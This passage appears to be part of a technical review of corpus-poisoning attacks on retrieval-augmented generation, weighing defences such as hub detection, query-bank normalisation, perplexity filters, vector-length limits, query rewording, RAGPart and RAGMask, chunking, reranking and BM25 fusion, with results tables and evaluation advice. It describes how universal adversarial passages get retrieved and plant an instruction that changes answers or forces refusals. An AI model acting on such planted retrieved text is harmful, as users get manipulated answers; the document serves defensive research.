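where $p_c$ is the share of the item's appearances that come from cluster $c$. With four clusters, an item that appears equally often for all of them has a spread of 1. One with 97% of its appearances in a single cluster and 1% in each of the others has a spread of 0.12.

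The scanner measures stability by adding random noise to the queries and checking whether the item still appears. If the items' vectors have length 1, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate shifts every item's score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. Stability therefore shows how far an item's score is above the thresholds. Text passages may do poorly on this measure because many thresholds seem to lie just below the passages' scores. The scanner gives frequency a weight of 1.0, spread 0.3 and stability 0.2, and adds further scores for special cases.

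A person then reviews the highest-scoring items, and the alert budget is the share of the collection that this person reviews. Habler and colleagues planted ten hubs in each of two picture collections of about 5,000 items each. With an alert budget of 0.2%, or ten items, the scanner found nine of the ten hubs. With 0.4%, it found all ten, along with ten false alarms. In a sample of financial texts, it found all five hubs with five alerts.

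With ten alerts on one of the picture collections, frequency alone found eight of the ten hubs, frequency with spread found all ten, and the full set of scores found nine, so the additional scores did not help there. The paper also claims 100% recall on the picture collections at a budget of 0.1%, which is impossible because that budget allows only five alerts and there are ten hubs.

### From 5,000 items to a million

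In the image tests, hubs made up 0.2% of the collection, the same share as the alert budget. An attacker who adds 100 passages to a collection of a million supplies only 0.01% of it. If the scanner still found 90% of those passages at a budget of 0.2%, it would flag 2,000 passages, with about 21 harmless ones for each of the 90 hostile ones.

A fixed score threshold might do much better. Habler and colleagues scanned a million clean MS MARCO passages, and every passage they flagged scored below 10, while the planted hubs in the smaller collections scored 13 to 17. If both results held in one corpus, an operator could review only items above 10 and have few false alarms. But they planted no hubs in the million passages, so the comparison uses scores from different collections.

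Corpus size also affects the score. With 10,000 queries and 20 results each, at most 200,000 passages can be retrieved, so at least 800,000 of the million would have a total of zero. The median and the MAD would then both be zero, and the formula above would divide by zero. A scan of this size needs far more sample queries or another measure of what is normal.

The planted hubs were also optimised vectors, not texts, so they resemble the bare centroids in earlier experiments more than passages an attacker could post. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on general queries, 100 text passages covered 9.5% of held-out queries on E5. If no two passages covered the same query, each would reach about 10 of every 10,000 queries, a much weaker signal than a vector retrieved for thousands. On Contriever, 100 passages covered 93.6%, an average of at least 94 of every 10,000 queries per passage. Hub detection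 should therefore work best on the retrievers where universal passages do the most damage.

### A passage about one subject

A passage confined to one topic is retrieved only for queries in a small part of the query space, so a detector that looks for high overall frequency or wide spread could miss it. Habler and colleagues measured a spread of 0.06 for such hubs, compared with 0.92 for universal ones.

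They placed ten hostile, topic-confined hubs in a collection that also held 15 harmless universal hubs. A scan over all queries, limited to ten alerts, found none of the hostile hubs because harmless ones filled the list. Yet a randomly chosen hostile hub outscored a randomly chosen ordinary item 99.5% of the time. The remaining 0.5% is 25 items in a collection of 5,000, enough to fill a list of ten, and would be 5,000 in a collection of a million passages.

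The scanner found all ten when it used only queries from the target topic. This requires the defender to know the topic or scan every topic separately. With 40 topics and ten alerts for each, a reviewer would have 400 items to read. A good general article about Harry Potter would also be retrieved for many Harry Potter questions, so frequency within a topic can't by itself separate a hostile passage from a useful one.

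Remedies for natural hubs have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, querybank normalisation, on their altered photographs. The system keeps a bank of typical queries and adjusts the similarity $s$ between an item and a user's query to

$$\eta=\frac{e^{\beta s}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\beta p_j}}$$

Here $p_1,\dots,p_K$ are the item's similarities to the $K$ bank queries closest to it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. If an item is close to many typical queries, its score has a large denominator, so it drops in the ranking. The system applies the correction when the top-ranked item has also appeared at the top for queries in the bank.

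The table gives results on ImageBind, in a collection of 5,000 photographs.

| Captions that the photograph targets | First place, without remedy | First place, with remedy | Top 10, without remedy | Top 10, with remedy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All captions | 85.1% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 12.2% |
| Captions containing one chosen word | 28.6% | 22.9% | 61.7% | 53.6% |
| One cluster of similar captions | 100.0% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

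Normalisation almost stopped the universal photograph from being retrieved and slightly improved ordinary search. It hardly affected the photographs aimed at a cluster, probably because few queries in the bank concern any one subject. It also cut the share of unrelated captions for which these photographs ranked first from 8.6% to 0.1%, removing a sign that could have exposed them.

Full protection also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds an item. When the system used a version more than 100 times faster, the universal photograph still reached the top 10 for 45.2% of captions. Zhang and colleagues tested only image search here, so the figures don't show how well the remedy would work on text.

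### Filters for odd text and long vectors

A defender can also check a passage before any query retrieves it. Zhong and colleagues scored text with GPT-2, which estimates how likely each token is given the tokens before it. The average log likelihood almost perfectly separated ten of their adversarial passages for Contriever from real Wikipedia text. Ten passages are a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because the search that produced them could replace any token without regard to grammar.

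A perplexity filter has less signal to detect when most of a document is real text. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, added optimised tokens to real documents and measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to minus the average log likelihood. Clean documents averaged 143, roughly equivalent to choosing among 143 equally likely tokens. On Natural Questions, documents altered to attack Contriever averaged 989 and those altered to attack ANCE averaged 5,726, but those for a multilingual version of E5 averaged only 113. They conclude that perplexity detects gradient-based attacks, but their E5 figures contradict this. Documents containing a copied query averaged 119, so the filter would miss them too.

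Vector length is a second warning sign on retrievers that rank by dot product. Zhong and colleagues limited every passage vector to a maximum length $\alpha$:

$$E_{\text{clip}}(p)=E_P(p)\,\frac{\min(\|E_P(p)\|,\alpha)}{\|E_P(p)\|}$$

Their paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make long vectors even longer. The results below, for 50 passages against Contriever on Natural Questions, make sense only with the fraction as written here.

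| Maximum length | Top-20 coverage of the attack | Ordinary top-20 accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| No limit | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| 2.25 | 7.2% | 52.4% |
| 2.00 | 3.2% | 52.6% |
| 1.75 | 0.6% | 53.4% |
| 1.50 | 0.2% | 52.2% |
| Cosine similarity (length ignored) | 0.0% | 49.8% |

Limiting vector length to 1.75 nearly stopped the attack and lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack on Contriever-MS also lost most of its success when they penalised long vectors. But Zhong and colleagues built their passages for the retriever without a limit. Limiting length makes the retriever behave more like one that uses cosine similarity, and universal passages can work on those too, especially for queries on one subject. Limiting length does nothing for retrievers that already use cosine similarity.

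Attacks adapted to a defence regain some of their success. When Zhang and colleagues adapted photographs to a system that transforms every image, the photographs still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

### Rewording the query or retrieving more text

Geng and colleagues tested several defences against UniC-RAG, their attack that uses 100 texts and splits the target queries into equal groups. In one defence, GPT-4o-mini reworded every query before the search. The table gives the results as shares of the 500 target queries, with five passages retrieved per query.

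| Collection | Coverage, original | Coverage, reworded | Answers changed, original | Answers changed, reworded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MS MARCO | 84.4% | 68.8% | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Natural Questions | 94.2% | 90.0% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| Wikipedia | 87.6% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 61.4% |
| HotpotQA | 99.6% | 100.0% | 90.8% | 91.0% |

Rewording helps most on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, and not at all on HotpotQA, where they average nearly 18. Rewording may move a short query further in the embedding space. But length can't be the whole explanation, because coverage fell by different amounts in the Wikipedia and Natural Questions rows, which use questions from the same source.

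Rewording a question is unlikely to stop a universal passage. If the passage works for questions the attacker never saw, it will probably work for a reworded question too. Rewording has a better chance when the passage only just clears the retrieval thresholds of known queries. Contriever is an unfavourable retriever for testing this defence because long vectors raise every score.

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues gave the language model 30, 40 or 50 passages instead of at most 20. A larger $k$ might let legitimate passages outweigh the adversarial ones in the prompt, though it can't reduce coverage.

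Retrieving more text can work against a per-query attack. If an attacker has written five texts for one question, those texts can fill all five places in the prompt when $k=5$. With $k=50$, at least 45 places go to other texts, some of which may contain the right answer. Zou and colleagues found that retrieving more text substantially weakened PoisonedRAG, their per-query attack.

However, UniC-RAG's texts all carry the same instruction. As $k$ grows, texts built for other groups of queries can enter the prompt and repeat it. The share of changed answers rose on three of the four collections. On HotpotQA it fell slightly but stayed above 95%.

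Geng and colleagues also tried InstructRAG, which has the language model explain how the retrieved texts support its answer. With texts designed to cause refusals, coverage was 99.6% and the model refused 70.4% of the queries. Without InstructRAG, similar texts had caused refusals for about 85% of queries on HotpotQA, so the method helped somewhat once the hostile text was in the prompt.

### Cutting up and masking documents

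RAGPart and RAGMask, which Pathmanathan and colleagues proposed in December 2025, change how the retriever scores a document. RAGPart splits each document into fragments, for example five, and embeds each one. It then averages the embeddings in every possible group of three, which gives each document ten embeddings. The system searches each of the ten sets of embeddings separately and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

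Averaging the fragments' embeddings limits the effect of a single hostile fragment. If one fragment's embedding has a dot product of 0.9 with the query's and two others have 0.1, the average of the three has a dot product of only 0.37. If the fragments were instead joined and embedded as one text, the hostile words could affect the whole embedding.

RAGMask starts with an ordinary search that returns more documents than the system needs. It hides a short stretch of each document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding a stretch lowers the similarity by a large amount, RAGMask removes that stretch. It then ranks the cleaned documents again.

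Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences only on per-query attacks. They altered irrelevant documents so that each would rank for a chosen question, using optimised tokens, a copy of the question or a paraphrase from a trained model. These attacks succeeded for up to 95% of queries without a defence and for at most 15% with either one.

Some of the attacks were weak because the search for optimised tokens was short. On multilingual E5, a longer search raised the success rate without a defence from 16% to 90%, but the defences still held it to 6% or less. None of these attacks was adapted to evade the defences.

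The defences made ordinary search noticeably worse, although the abstract describes them as preserving the retriever's usefulness. The table shows the share of Natural Questions queries for which the system found at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

| Retriever | No defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
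| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

The RAGMask figures here are for masks of one token, while those for attacks are for masks of ten, so they don't describe the same setting. A separate test on financial questions measured attacks and ordinary search in the same setting, with a more favourable result. With masks of 25 tokens and a moderate tolerance for drops in similarity, RAGMask cut the success of the paraphrase attack from 95% to 9%, while ordinary search fell only from 74% to 71%.

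It is hard to predict how either defence would handle a universal passage. These passages often consist almost entirely of optimised tokens, so RAGPart would have no benign fragments to dilute them. But the tokens were chosen to work together, so fragments of the passage may have quite different embeddings from the whole. RAGMask depends on a few words supplying most of the similarity, which may not be true when the search has optimised the whole passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge that neither defence can remove a false statement that is relevant to the question.

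### Chunking and reranking

Most attack experiments index the injected text whole and pass the retriever's top results straight to the language model. Many deployed systems split documents into chunks before indexing them, then use a reranker, a second model that reads the query together with each candidate passage. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing per-query attacks with and without these steps.

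Chunking and reranking can weaken attacks designed without them in mind, but they offer much less protection against an attack adapted to the full pipeline. With retrieval alone, the unadapted attacks produced the chosen answer for 84% to 96% of queries, depending on the collection and the language model. Adding chunking and reranking reduced this to 12% to 37%. The adapted attack succeeded for 89% to 96% of queries against the full pipeline, and four existing defences lowered its success only to between 65% and 86%.

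To measure the effect of chunking, Nie and colleagues compared the best chunk's similarity to the query with that of the whole hostile document. For the three existing attacks, the best 128-character chunk kept a median of 30% to 34% of the document's similarity. In their experiments, chunks needed to keep about 70% to survive reranking reliably. But 128 characters is about 20 English words, far shorter than DPR's 100-word passages or UniC-RAG's 100-token chunks. Larger chunks kept much more of the similarity.

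It is uncertain how much each step contributes, partly because the paper's text and tables are inconsistent about how much the parts of the adapted attack matter. The paper's percentages are based on generated answers, so they don't measure coverage.

Nie and colleagues did not test universal passages. Chunking might not split a short universal passage, but it can mix the passage with neighbouring text. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with the Harry Potter books, injected passages were mixed with neighbouring text in this way, and the application still retrieved them for most questions.

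Reranking may be the greater obstacle. If the retriever passes 50 candidates to the reranker, an injected passage only has to rank in the top 50 at first. The reranker then scores it against the actual question, and a string of words chosen to match an average of many questions will often answer none of them. Rerankers can also be attacked. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found tokens that shifted documents in the rankings for a whole set of queries. An experiment would have to include both retrieval and reranking to show how many queries a passage can still reach.

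### Word matching in the pipeline

Some systems combine embedding search with BM25. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, used a common formula for merging two ranked lists:

$$\mathrm{score}(p)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{60+r_i(p)}$$

where $r_i(p)$ is the passage's rank in list $i$, and a list that doesn't contain the passage adds nothing. A universal passage that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the BM25 list scores $1/61$, or about 0.016. A real passage in 40th place on both lists scores $2/100$, or 0.020. In fact, any passage in the top 61 of both lists would outrank the universal one. Merging could thus turn BM25's resistance into useful protection, provided that enough real passages appear on both lists.

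Sung and colleagues' stress test, from November 2026, used documents written for individual queries, so it did not test this. For each of 623 queries, they added up to five documents that contained the query or some of its words. With five full copies per query, BM25 ranked at least one in its top 10 for every query in a collection of scientific claims and for 87.6% of queries in a medical collection. The corresponding figures for the merged system were 100% and 91.0%. BGE-small, a modern embedding model, returned a copy of the query every time in both collections.

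They then tried rejecting any document that contained at least 95% of the query's words, weighted by rarity. This removed all the full copies. With no attack, the filter lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.465 to 0.440 on the scientific collection and from 0.267 to 0.134 on the medical collection. The medical queries have only about 2.5 useful words on average, so many relevant documents contain all of them. The filter would also be poorly suited to catching universal passages, which can rank highly without containing most of a query's words.

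### What a sound test reports

A test of universal passages needs several retrievers, including some that rank by cosine similarity, because coverage varies so much between retrievers. A defence that works on Contriever may only be correcting that model's tendency to produce long vectors.

An evaluation should use queries that the attacker did not use, with separate results for queries on one subject and queries in general. If coverage is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 300 queries and 14 with 50. That margin accounts only for the choice of queries. Repeating the attack shows how much the result also depends on the search. Repeated attacks by Li and colleagues showed that this can matter just as much.

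Coverage at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 passages, shows whether a few documents are enough. Each figure should be reported with the size of the corpus and the number of queries the attacker targets at once. For example, Sung and colleagues found that five documents for one query made up only 0.10% of the scientific collection. When they added five for every query, hostile documents made up 22.45% of the collection, and those written for one query began to appear for others. In the medical collection, one retriever returned a document written for the query in 80.5% of cases, but returned some hostile document in 96.6%.

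A test of a defence should repeat the attack after adapting it to the defence, and measure ordinary search with the defence on. It should also record whether the results still contain useful evidence. When Sung and colleagues attacked the merged system with five documents per query, every scientific query returned a hostile document, but 54.7% also returned a relevant one. A test of a detector should report the number of alerts as well as recall, using a corpus of realistic size that contains the hostile passages.

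Evaluations of the full pipeline should also report a figure for each stage. Suppose ten injected passages reach the first 50 candidates for 60 of 100 held-out queries, the reranker leaves one in the top five for 15 queries, and the language model gives the attacker's answer for 6. The last figure alone would not show how much the system depends on its reranker, which an operator would need to know before replacing it with a cheaper one.
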